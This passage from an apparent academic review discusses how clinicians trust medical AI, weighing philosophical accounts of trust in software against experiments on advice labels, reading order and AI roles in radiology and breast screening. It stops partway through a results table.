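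The evidence for educated consent is more mixed. Several participants in the German experiments said that they would trust the doctor more if she explained the AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) surveyed 546 Chinese adults about their own use of AI, not their doctors' use of it. Those who said that AI had helped them understand a diagnosis also tended to trust their doctors more, which is consistent with the German responses but is only a correlation. In Liège, some patients wanted more information so that they could take part in decisions, while others preferred to leave complicated matters to the doctor and might not be reassured by a compulsory conversation about algorithms. The advertisement study also shows that telling people about AI without an explanation can lower trust. A hospital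 that met the rule with a one-line notice could therefore end up with less trust than one that said nothing, though it would have been more honest with its patients.

Patients who want a doctor to vouch for the AI assume that the doctor can tell when it is wrong. The doctors in Liège were less sure that they could. They remained responsible for decisions made using software they could neither alter nor inspect, and one radiologist complained that it "will never say that it doesn't know".

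## How does trust in a role differ from trust in competence, and can software be given either?

A clinician who cannot inspect a system can still judge it by the position other people have given it and by what she knows about its results. Suppose a radiologist starts at a new hospital where an image reader has already sorted her chest X-rays by urgency. She has never used the software, but she can assume that a regulator cleared it, that the hospital had reasons for buying it and that her colleagues have worked from its lists for some time. If she starts at the top of the list for those reasons, she trusts the system because of its role. If she has read the department's audit and knows how often the software put an urgent case near the bottom, her trust is based on its competence.

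The distinction between trust in a role and trust in competence is an interpretation of LaRosa and Danks, not their wording. They mainly contrast behavioral trust with understanding trust, and they treat a role as a way to reach either. Trust in competence is closest to behavioral trust because a clinician usually bases it on a system's record, and it has the same limitation. A good record with adults is no basis for predicting how a system will do with premature babies, so the clinician needs to know its record on patients like the one she is treating.

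LaRosa and Danks attach a presumption of skill to a doctor's role, which is mostly safe with doctors but risky with software. When a hospital introduces a program as a "second reader", it uses the name of a job that radiologists do, and staff may expect more of the program than its developers built into it. For example, a radiologist looking for lung nodules will also mention a broken rib, but a program trained only to find nodules will not.

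### Trust without acquaintance

The idea of trusting a role comes from research on organisations. Roderick Kramer's review *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999) covers the forms trust takes at work and the conditions that produce them. One is role-based trust, which Kramer regards as presumptive because people give it to someone who holds a position without knowing anything about that particular person. They can do so because they know roughly how hard the position is to get, what training it takes and what happens to people who abuse it. LaRosa and Danks do not cite Kramer, but their example of the garage mechanic fits his account closely.

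In 1996, Kramer, Debra Meyerson and Karl Weick used the term "swift trust" for trust in temporary teams, whose members have no history together and must decide at once whether to rely on each other. A surgeon and an anaesthetist who meet for the first time at an operation, for example, each rely largely on the other's role. Kramer's *Collective Trust within Organizations* also describes trust in an organisation and its members as a whole. A radiologist who trusts her hospital in this way may also trust whatever software it buys.

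Kramer's reasons for trusting a role apply unevenly to software. Regulators and purchasing committees act as a barrier to entry, and development and testing take the place of training. Accountability is the weakest fit, because a program has no equivalent of the licence a doctor knows she can lose if she keeps missing cancers. The program's maker may lose customers or its clearance, but the radiologist has probably never met anyone who works there.

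The things that give a system its role also differ in how much evidence they provide of its competence. Clearance means at least that an outside body has considered the maker's case for the product. A hospital may have bought the system after comparing several products on its own scans, or only because the company already supplied its record software. The system's place in the workflow may be no evidence of its accuracy, though it probably affects a clinician's day the most. If a result appears on the screen before she opens the image, she has to deal with it, whoever decided to put it there.

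Regulatory clearance alone has not convinced clinicians. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024, yet hesitancy about the routine use of AI persisted. The paper attributes this partly to doubts about the people who make the tools.

### Four combinations

A system can have a strong or a weak role, and its competence can be high or low. In an invented example, an eye clinic runs every patient's retinal photographs through a cleared program that looks for diabetic damage. Last year the staff checked its results on 2,000 of their own patients and found few errors. The program's role is strong and its competence is high, and an ophthalmologist there has good reason to rely on it for the same kind of patient.

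A hospital's sepsis alarm may have an equally strong role with much less evidence of competence. The alarm is part of the electronic record, a protocol requires nurses to respond, and managers count the responses. None of this makes the alarm accurate, and some sepsis alarms have performed worse than expected. A nurse who takes the protocol as evidence of accuracy, assuming that her hospital checked, trusts the alarm too much, though she hasn't been careless.

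Suppose a hospital's researchers build a model to predict kidney failure. They run it in the background for a year, compare its predictions with what happens to the patients, and find it very accurate. The model has no regulatory clearance and isn't built into the patient record, so the researchers email its predictions to the wards in a spreadsheet. A busy doctor who ignores the spreadsheet trusts the hospital's best predictor too little, because nothing about the model's role suggests she should look at it.

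The remaining combination is a weak role with low competence. For example, a junior doctor might photograph a mole on a dark-skinned patient with a free app trained almost entirely on images of pale skin. Nobody has approved the app for this use, and he has no reason to believe its answer. He might follow the answer anyway because the app is on his phone and no dermatologist is available.

In the eye clinic and with the phone app, a clinician who considered only the system's role would reach the right conclusion about its competence. Trusting a role is probably a tolerable habit for this reason, because regulators and hospitals do keep out a good deal of bad software. But the habit fails with the sepsis alarm and the kidney model, and only in those cases could an observer tell whether a clinician trusts the system's role or its competence. For example, someone who watched an ophthalmologist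 accept the retina program's results all day could not tell whether she had read the audit.

### A licence and a clearance

A role is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a doctor, mainly because a product clearance covers much less than a medical licence. A licence certifies that a doctor has studied the whole body and worked under supervision with many kinds of patient, and she should recognise when a case is beyond her and call someone else. Software is cleared for a stated use, such as finding bleeding in the brain on CT scans of adults, which offers no assurance about children or a different kind of scan. A doctor who uses a system therefore needs to know exactly what its clearance covers, just as a patient needs to know what a doctor's licence covers in LaRosa and Danks's argument.

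Even within a system's stated use, the chance that a flagged patient has the disease depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. In an emergency department where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 180 of them and 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so about 69% of its flags are correct. In a screening clinic where only 20 of every 1,000 have the disease, it flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 healthy patients, so about 16% of its flags are correct. The system's clearance and advertised accuracy are the same in both places. A doctor who moves from the emergency department to the clinic will usually expect less disease and interpret the signs accordingly, but the system's output will stay the same unless someone adjusts it.

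In practice the sensitivity and specificity may change too, because another hospital has different scanners, patients with different illnesses and staff who record things differently. They may also change if the maker releases a new version.

In one respect, however, a careful test of software is better evidence of competence than a doctor's licence. Thousands of doctors hold the same licence but vary widely in skill, so the licence reveals little about how one compares with another. Every copy of a fixed program gives the same output for the same image, so a careful test of one copy is a test of them all. That advantage holds only if the images resemble those in the test. It mostly disappears with LLMs, which suppliers often replace and which can give different answers to the same question.

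### Can anyone trust software?

A hospital can give software a role by installing it, and anyone with enough cases can measure its competence. Whether a clinician can trust the software the way she trusts a colleague is a separate question. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes that many authors strongly oppose the idea. *Intentional machines* (2022) distinguishes two of their objections, that trusting AI is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous when the stakes are as high as in medicine.

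In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley supports the charge of confusion with two examples of reliance, only the second of which involves trust. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine and return at seven every Monday for a month, and is relying on her to do the same next Monday. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to the family doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she can help.

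Philosophers have distinguished trust from mere reliance in several ways. For Russell Hardin, a patient who trusts his doctor must believe that she takes his interests into account because they are his. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, he counts on her goodwill. Others think that he expects her to help because he believes she ought to, whereas someone who merely relies on her predicts what she will do. Hatherley points out that software meets none of these conditions, since it has no motives and nobody can sensibly blame it. If an AI misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people look to the designers, the doctor or the hospital. He concludes that people can rely on AI, as they rely on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it.

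Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, reaches the same conclusion by setting out the conditions for trust. Someone who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do it and is vulnerable if it does not. AI can meet these conditions. But the other party must also be able to betray people, not just let them down as a broken lift does, and must act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. Ryan thinks AI can neither betray anyone nor act from these motives.

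Like Mayer and colleagues, Ryan does not think that predictability is enough for trust. He takes an example from Nancy Potter of a sexist employer who treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His female staff can predict that he will treat them well, but they have no reason to trust him. Ryan would call their attitude reliance, and he would say the same of a doctor's attitude to an accurate AI.

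Part of this dispute is about what the word "trust" means. Lee and See's definition covers machines, so by their standard a nurse can trust an alarm. Philosophers who say trust requires goodwill are describing something narrower, and psychologists can accept that it exists.

Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy lets the companies that develop and use it deflect responsibility for its mistakes. He proposes the term "reliable AI" instead, but this might not help much. The students in Pezzo and Pezzo's experiments seemed to shift some blame from the doctor to the computer even though nobody had called the computer trustworthy.

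If Hatherley and Ryan are right that nobody can trust software, a radiologist deciding whether to accept a finding would do nothing differently, because the evidence about the system's accuracy is the same whether she calls her attitude trust or reliance. But researchers could stop asking clinicians whether a program is benevolent and ask about its maker instead. What looks like trust in a system's role would have to be trust in the regulator, the company and the hospital that gave it the role. Ryan allows for this kind of trust, comparing it to that of an airline passenger who resents the airline after bad service. A hospital that accepted this view would tell its staff who is responsible for each system's performance and how to reach that person.

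Like LaRosa and Danks, Hatherley is mainly concerned with patients. He argues that if AI comes to outperform doctors in diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment, doctors will be obliged to defer to it, and patients will then depend on something they cannot trust. This may not follow, because doctors already defer completely to a laboratory analyser about a patient's potassium level, and the patient still trusts the doctor who ordered the test and decides what to do about the result. Hatherley agrees that AI would do little harm to trust if it remained a tool like a thermometer. The harm he describes would come from doctors handing over many judgements, and a system could be far more accurate than any doctor at one of these without displacing doctors.

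### Trust as leaving something unchecked

Ferrario and colleagues, replying to Hatherley, defend a notion of trust that does not require the trusted party to be human. On their account, trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control. At first a doctor compares the system's answers with what she later learns about her patients. After enough cases she has settled beliefs about how well it performs and what errors it makes, and she stops spending time revising them.

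This definition fits clinicians better than those that require goodwill. A doctor who accepts every result at a glance trusts the system more than a doctor who examines each image first, and researchers already record how often people check.

The account has trouble with Stan. If he is so sure of Jane's routine that he stops watching her house, he relies on her with little monitoring, but it still seems odd to say that he trusts her. A doctor with 90 patients to see raises a similar problem, because she may check nothing for lack of time and be uneasy about it all day. Ferrario and colleagues need trust to be a disposition that comes from her beliefs about the system. Otherwise, any result she left unchecked would count as trusted, whatever her reason for not checking it.

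Their view also makes trust very similar to automation bias. Whether a doctor who has stopped checking a system's answers is saving time sensibly or failing to notice errors depends on what she knew when she stopped. Suppose she has followed up 100 answers and found no mistakes. By a standard calculation, she can be 95% confident that the system's error rate on such patients is below about 3%. If only five of the 100 patients had dark skin, the same calculation for dark-skinned patients gives an upper limit of about 45%. Her experience justifies leaving the system unchecked for most of her patients, but hardly does so for those with dark skin.

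Hospitals that adopted this account would therefore have to decide how many cases a clinician should check before she stops, for which patients, and what should make her start again, such as a new software version. Someone else would also have to keep measuring the software's performance, since a clinician who has stopped checking would struggle to notice a decline.

### A sports car that does not love you back

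Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections to Hatherley. One is that not every account of trust excludes machines. Mark Coeckelbergh, for instance, holds that calling an artificial agent trustworthy means believing that it will do what people expect. Mainz does not insist that this account is correct, and he accepts that it may reduce trust to reliability. Ryan, who also discusses Coeckelbergh's position, would certainly say that it does, and he calls such trust misplaced. The objection shows that Hatherley has not considered every definition of trust, but it does little to show that he has chosen the wrong one.

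Mainz's better objection is that it may not matter whether medical AI can be trustworthy. If trust requires motives, a statistical model trivially cannot be trustworthy, and nobody should mind. He compares criticising medical AI on this ground to criticising a vintage sports car "for not loving you back". In his view, people mostly want accurate and consistent output from an algorithm, and if it performs better than doctors, all things considered, they are obliged to follow it.

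For a clinician looking at a single scan, this seems right. It is less convincing where nobody has agreed what good performance is. A treatment recommender may be very reliable at choosing the drug that most lowers blood pressure, while the patient cares more about not feeling dizzy. A doctor with goodwill towards the patient would find this out and change her aim. The recommender would keep choosing drugs to lower blood pressure, and its accuracy figures would look excellent. Mainz adds that people should care about bias as well as accuracy, and "all things considered" could cover the patient's preferences, but somebody would still have to weigh them. In practice, accepting his objection would mean spending less effort on whether clinicians trust a system and more on measuring how well it performs, provided that this included asking whether it performs well at the right task.

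Mainz also rejects Hatherley's claim that a patient's trust in a doctor normally creates moral obligations. In his counterexample, Smith and his doctor, Jones, are both Jehovah's Witnesses. Smith will survive surgery only with a transfusion of his daughter's blood. He refuses it and trusts Jones not to tell his wife, an atheist, that it was possible. Jones stays silent and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Smith's trust gave Jones a moral duty to keep quiet, whatever the law requires.

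Many doctors would disagree, because they regard confidentiality as a moral duty and not just a legal one. An unconscious patient is a better example for Mainz's purpose. He trusts nobody, yet the emergency doctor has the same obligations to him as if he were awake, because her duties come from her role. When a hospital gives a program part of a doctor's work, the program does not acquire the duties that go with it, so the hospital must make sure a person still has them.

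*Intentional machines* and *Trust in Medical AI* take positions between the two camps. *Intentional machines* defends trust in medical AI by arguing that systems carry intentions that people have built into them, and proposes judging a system by its reliability, its competence and those intentions. For example, if developers set an alarm to sound at the slightest sign of sepsis, they have decided that false alarms are better than missed cases, and a nurse who knows this can understand the alarm better. *Trust in Medical AI*, on diabetes apps, treats trust between humans and trust between a human and an AI as two notions that share a core of reliance, vulnerability to risk and adherence to ethical principles. Both proposals make sense of trust in AI without assuming that software cares about anyone. They also direct clinicians' attention to the people who built the software, as Ryan wanted.

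### When the clinician and the system disagree

How a doctor should respond when a system contradicts her depends partly on the system's role. Bjerring and Busch, whom both Hatherley and Mainz quote, argue that a practitioner who knows of a more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable source should treat it as an expert and adjust her own verdict to match. This amounts to giving the system the role of an authority.

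Suppose a doctor answers a yes/no diagnostic question correctly for 80% of patients, a system does so for 90%, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 patients, they disagree about 260, and the system is right about 180 of those and the doctor about 80. If she always defers to the system, 900 patients get the correct diagnosis, compared with 800 if she always keeps to her own answer. On these figures, Bjerring and Busch's advice to defer is good, even though following it means she gives up a correct answer for 80 patients.

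A hospital could instead treat the system as a second opinion. When two doctors disagree, each can explain her reasoning and reconsider, but most systems can do neither, so someone else has to settle the disagreement. If a third clinician reviews the 260 disputed cases and gets 85% of them right, 941 patients receive the correct diagnosis. She would match the result of always deferring if she got only about 69% right. This calculation is optimistic because the disputed cases will often be hard, and it leaves out the cost of a third clinician. The gain comes entirely from consulting the system as a colleague instead of treating it as an authority, since neither the doctor nor the software has improved.

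If the system is a tool, a clinician who disagrees with its reading looks for an explanation. A doctor whose thermometer shows a normal temperature in a patient who feels burning hot takes the temperature again, and the decision remains hers. If the system is an alarm, a nurse who responds to a sepsis alert need only accept that someone should check the patient, not that the patient has sepsis. She can think the alarm is probably wrong and still be right to go, because the visit takes only a few minutes and a missed case could be fatal.

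The system's role settles the procedure doctors follow, but the procedure is only good if the system is competent. If the system in the example were right for only 70% of patients, a doctor who always deferred to it would reduce the number of correct diagnoses from 800 to 700. The obligation to defer therefore applies only where somebody has shown that the system is better than the doctor, and for a long time few researchers tried to show this. Hatherley cites a 2019 review of comparisons between deep learning and clinicians. Of the 31,587 articles its search returned, only 14 compared the two on the same test cases.

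Even a system that has earned the role of an authority is an authority only on the question it answers. In its summary of an argument by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes believing an AI's output from acting on it. Acting may require stronger evidence, depending on the stakes, as well as assurance that the system is fair. A doctor might accept a system's estimate that a patient has a 70% chance of cancer and still not operate, because the patient is 92 and does not want surgery. That decision does not contradict the system's output, which concerns only the diagnosis.

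She may also have information that the system lacks. Bjerring and Busch's rule concerns a better-informed source, and a system with a better track record may still have less information than she does about a particular patient. If the patient told her this morning that he stopped taking his tablets a week ago, and nobody has updated his record, the system's answer will be based on him still taking them. She should enter the missing fact and run the system again if she can, and otherwise use her own judgement.

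## Does the role given to an AI system change how far clinicians follow it?

When a hospital installs a system, it usually decides what staff will call it, whether they see its answer before or after forming their own, and which part of the work it does. A radiologist who keeps overruling a new "second reader" may be reacting to any of these. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by changing the label on the advice, the order in which the doctor and the software give their answers, or the software's job in a screening programme. So far, order seems to affect doctors' decisions more than the label does. The evidence about the software's job is mostly indirect.

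### The same advice under two labels

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to review eight chest X-rays online. Each X-ray came with a short clinical history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but one group of doctors read that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the other that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the adviser's record was "on par with experts in the field". The adviser therefore had the same role and stated competence in both groups, and only the label differed.

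After each case, the doctors used seven-point scales to say how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. Radiologists' combined ratings were about half a point lower when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly.

The doctors also accepted or rejected the suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Gaube and colleagues scored any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever alternative the doctor proposed, so their accuracy score measures appropriate reliance. The label had no significant effect on this score in either group, although the result for the non-radiologists was fairly close to significance (P = .08). The radiologists rated the AI's advice lower than a colleague's but followed it about as readily.

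Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists really thought. Either way, a hospital that surveyed its radiologists about a new system would have learned little about whether they would follow its advice.

The accuracy of the advice mattered far more than its label. Radiologists were about 40% more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38%. Wrong advice was especially damaging in two cases where the disease was in a part of the image that readers often overlook, such as the area behind the heart. Doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones, so some seem to have accepted wrong advice despite doubts.

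Of the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both. Of the other doctors, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors at these extremes "susceptible" and "critical", but two cases are too few to establish that a particular doctor is either. The radiologists as a group accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. If they had decided each case by coin toss, about 25% would have accepted both and 25% would have rejected both, which is close to the actual result. The other doctors accepted about 62% of the wrong diagnoses, and at that rate chance alone would have led about 39% to accept both and 14% to reject both. Some doctors may well be easier to mislead than others, but none of the characteristics the researchers measured, including experience and attitude to AI, predicted which ones.

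The experiment also cannot show how many errors the advice caused, because no doctor gave a diagnosis before seeing it and no group worked without it.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, repeated the comparison of labels with 222 doctors from the same specialties. This time all the advice was correct, and some of it came with an annotation on the X-ray showing where to look. The researchers analysed six of the eight cases, leaving out a normal one that had nothing to annotate and one that had lost its annotation to a technical fault.

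Radiologists no longer rated advice lower when it carried the AI label. According to the abstract, doctors rated the AI's advice higher, but the detailed results show no significant effect of the label on ratings in either group. The label did affect accuracy when the researchers analysed all the doctors together. Without annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 2.1 times as high under the AI label. With annotations, the same statistical model implies that they were only about 1.2 times as high, though the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance. Within each specialty, the advantage of the AI label was 3% to 4% and not statistically significant.

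Because every suggestion was right, a doctor who accepted them all would have scored 100%. A higher score under the AI label therefore means doctors agreed with the advice more often, and they might have agreed more often with wrong advice too. Radiologists were also slightly more confident in their diagnoses when they believed the advice came from an AI, which would be a problem if the AI were wrong. The annotations improved non-radiologists' accuracy by nearly 6%, perhaps because they gave these doctors something to check.

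The two experiments give no reason to expect doctors to ignore advice just because software produced it. Radiologists in the earlier experiment had a low opinion of AI advice, but that opinion may have faded by the time of the follow-up. It may also have depended on their seeing some wrong advice, which the follow-up did not include.

### When the software reads first

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, and somebody else settles any disagreement. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied how the second reader treats the first reader's opinion. They used a different arrangement, in which the second reader could see the areas the first had marked as suspicious. She could accept or dismiss those marks or add her own, and her decision was final.

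The researchers used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system, Breast-SlimView, each did a first reading. Four other radiologists then read every case. For each second reader, the researchers chose at random whether a case came with marks from the AI or from one of the five radiologists, and whether to reveal the source. All the marks looked the same, so a second reader could not identify the AI by the shape of its boxes.

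The job of first reader stayed the same throughout. What changed was who did it and whether the second reader knew.

| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's accuracy | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

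These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives the AI's own accuracy as 80.8%, apparently because it mixes figures for the first reading with those for the final decision.

Second readers improved accuracy by almost seven percentage points after the AI's reading and by half a point after a radiologist's. But they had more errors to correct after the AI's reading, and they left enough of them uncorrected that their final decisions were still less accurate than those made after a radiologist's reading. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that in ordinary screening, where about 0.6% of women have cancer, the second readers would recall 208 of every 1,000 women for more tests after an AI reading and 168 after a radiologist's.

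The paper separates two questions that these totals combine. The *total effect* is the change in final accuracy when an AI replaces a radiologist as first reader. It includes the AI's extra mistakes and any difference in how second readers treat its opinion. The odds of a correct final decision were 0.75 times as high when the AI read first. The *controlled direct effect* is the difference that remains when the first reading is equally right or wrong in both cases. By this measure, the odds were 2.14 times as high when the AI read first (the abstract gives 2.05).

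An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose second readers correct 40 of every 100 errors that radiologists make, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 2.14 gives 1.43, which means correcting about 59 of every 100 errors that the AI makes. In 100 readings, the AI makes 26 errors, about 11 of which remain uncorrected, while a radiologist makes 15 or 16, about nine of which remain uncorrected. Patients would still be better off with the radiologist, even though second readers catch a larger share of the AI's errors. Doubling the odds also does not double the probability, which here rises only from 40% to 59%. The abstract implies that it does when it describes second readers as about twice as likely to overturn an AI's error.

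Sossavi and colleagues say the second readers corrected the AI more readily out of well-informed scepticism. Before the study, all four had received a summary of the AI's performance and common failures. But half the time they did not know whether the marks came from the AI, so scepticism about AI cannot easily explain the whole difference.

The AI's mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. It often marked harmless calcium deposits, and second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about the larger deposits, compared with 21% of those about benign masses. The statistical model accounts for whether a reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was, so the odds ratio of 2.14 is an uncertain measure of how doctors feel about following an AI.

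Disclosure provides better evidence about attitudes because the researchers assigned it at random. When second readers knew who had read first, their odds of a correct final decision were 1.42 times as high as when they did not know, and 1.58 times as high after adjusting for whether the first reading was correct. Both estimates combine cases first read by the AI with cases first read by a radiologist, so they do not isolate the effect of knowing that the first reader was the AI.

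The paper also reports that disclosure raised the "correction rate" from 13.64% to 19.09%, and defines this as the share of first-reader errors that the second reader corrected. But the percentages are probably corrections as a share of all readings, including those with no error to correct. Sixty and 84 corrections in 440 readings would give these percentages and the reported test statistic, whereas the paper's table of outcomes shows second readers correcting 213 of 446 errors, or 48%. It is unclear whether the percentages cover only the AI's readings, as the abstract suggests, or the radiologists' as well. Disclosure does appear to have prompted more corrections (P = .029), but the paper doesn't establish how much it raised a second reader's chance of catching a given error.

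Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers, mostly small or subtle, that the AI had marked correctly, but none that a radiologist had marked. Seven of the dismissals occurred when readers were told that the marks came from an AI and six when they were not, so this knowledge is unlikely to be the reason. Perhaps second readers learned from the AI's frequent false alarms to dismiss faint findings, or perhaps its boxes did not direct their attention to the right place.

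These results differ from those of Gaube and colleagues, who found that the label did not change behaviour, possibly because clinicians were told different things about the AI's competence. CHEST-AI was described as being as good as an expert, whereas the second readers of the mammograms had read about the AI's weaknesses. The label may affect reliance mainly when it gives the clinician some information about competence. If so, knowing that advice came from an AI mainly helps doctors who know what that AI tends to get wrong.

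The study has other weaknesses as evidence about ordinary screening. It had only four second readers, who had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and a far higher proportion of the women had cancer than in any screening programme. At least one author was affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the software.

### Before or after the doctor's own answer

In the experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues, patients trusted a doctor more when she made her own assessment before looking at the AI's diagnosis. But her decisions may not improve if she then pays little attention to that diagnosis.

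In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of showing radiologists an AI's output from the start or only after they had given a provisional answer. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the software. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight saw it after giving provisional answers for all 33 findings, which they could then change. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding, and a red triangle flagged those at 60% or above.

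| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Flagged findings reported, not critical | 76% | 65% |
| Flagged findings reported, critical | 67% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
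| Images for which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists agreed more with the AI's output when they saw it from the start, whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information one receives. Anchoring hardly affected critical findings, which need immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined the images more thoroughly for those.

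Comparing findings on either side of the 60% threshold helps show whether the red triangles affected what radiologists reported. The AI's confidence is almost the same for a finding at 59% and one at 60%, but only the latter gets a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the output at once, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who answered before seeing it, the share rose from 25% to 40%. Part of both increases probably reflects real differences between the two sets of findings, but the extra 13 points in the group that saw the triangles from the start are most likely due to the triangles.

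The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 decisions, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes mental effort, and cite earlier research showing that people find it hard to reverse their decisions. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but those who answered first were much less inclined to say the AI had saved them time.

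When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they also wanted a colleague's opinion less often if they had answered before seeing the AI's output (9% of cases) than if they had seen it from the start (22%). The rates varied widely between individuals, and some never asked for a second opinion. But if the pattern is real, making doctors answer first may discourage them from seeking another opinion when it would be most useful.

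Showing the AI's output immediately raised accuracy by about two points when the AI was right and lowered it by about four when it was wrong. At those rates, showing it immediately raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than twice as often as it is wrong. This AI was right about 94% of the time, so showing its output immediately looks like the better choice, but the differences are small and come from only 19 people. High accuracy was also fairly easy to reach, because only 7% of the findings were present and a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

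The participants may also have been less careful than usual, or less willing to reconsider, because they were reading the X-rays for an experiment and knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers. They had one image of each dog and no clinical history, while in practice they would normally have had more images and a history.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders in a very different task. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written patient cases using GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. The researchers had given it detailed instructions for collaborating with a doctor. Twenty-seven doctors read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, entered them together with the case, and then kept or revised them. In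 both groups, the software could compare the doctor's answers with its own and criticise each diagnosis.

Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored an average of 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it doesn't show that the orders are equivalent. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that matter most for treatment.

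Both experiments therefore give some reason to doubt that answering first makes a doctor more accurate. But the doctors who answered first in this trial were much more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A third of them entered only what the instructions required and asked the AI nothing further, compared with 11% of the doctors who saw its opinion first. All of that third still changed an answer.

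The difference may come from the advice as much as from the doctors. Unlike a red triangle, an LLM gives reasons and comments on the doctor's own ideas. A doctor can also add a diagnosis to her list without admitting she was wrong, but she can't do that when changing her answer on whether a finding is present. The trial's instructions also required doctors who answered first to revise or keep their answers, so they could hardly overlook the choice.

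The trial's main outcome was the quality of the doctors' answers. A higher score could come from following more good advice, rejecting more bad advice or thinking harder about the case, so the result is only indirect evidence about reliance. The doctors were volunteers, most of whom already used generative AI, and at least 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work. Less enthusiastic doctors might have responded differently to the two orders.

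The order also changed the AI's advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial suggestions 48% of the time when it had seen them first and 3% of the time when it had not, although the researchers had instructed it to disregard the doctor's answers when producing its own. A second opinion is valuable largely because the two parties make different mistakes, and an AI that has read the doctor's answer may repeat hers. Its agreement should therefore reassure her less than if it had reached the same diagnosis independently. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the software record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

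A breast screening programme can keep radiologists' first readings independent of the AI and assign a later meeting to reconsider them, so that radiologists aren't each left to reopen their own decisions. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a prospective study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. They saw it only at a consensus meeting, where they and a programme director decided which women needed more tests. Cases with an AI risk score of 10 went to the meeting even if neither radiologist had been suspicious. The meeting may still not take the AI's result seriously. Sossavi and colleagues cite findings from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which an AI replaced one of the two readers, that consensus discussions gave less weight to the AI's flags than to those of radiologists.

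### Sorting the list or marking the image

A direct test of role would give the same clinicians the same software in different jobs and tell them the same things about its competence. None of these experiments did this. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) came closest by examining two jobs an AI might do. In triage, it sorts mammograms by risk before anyone reads them. In concurrent support, it marks suspicious areas while the radiologist reads.

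The researchers selected 758 mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half were from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the double reading and the consensus discussions, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The researchers compared the three radiologists' decisions with those the hospital's screening radiologists had originally made.

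| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening decisions | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone, before any discussion | 69% | 96% |

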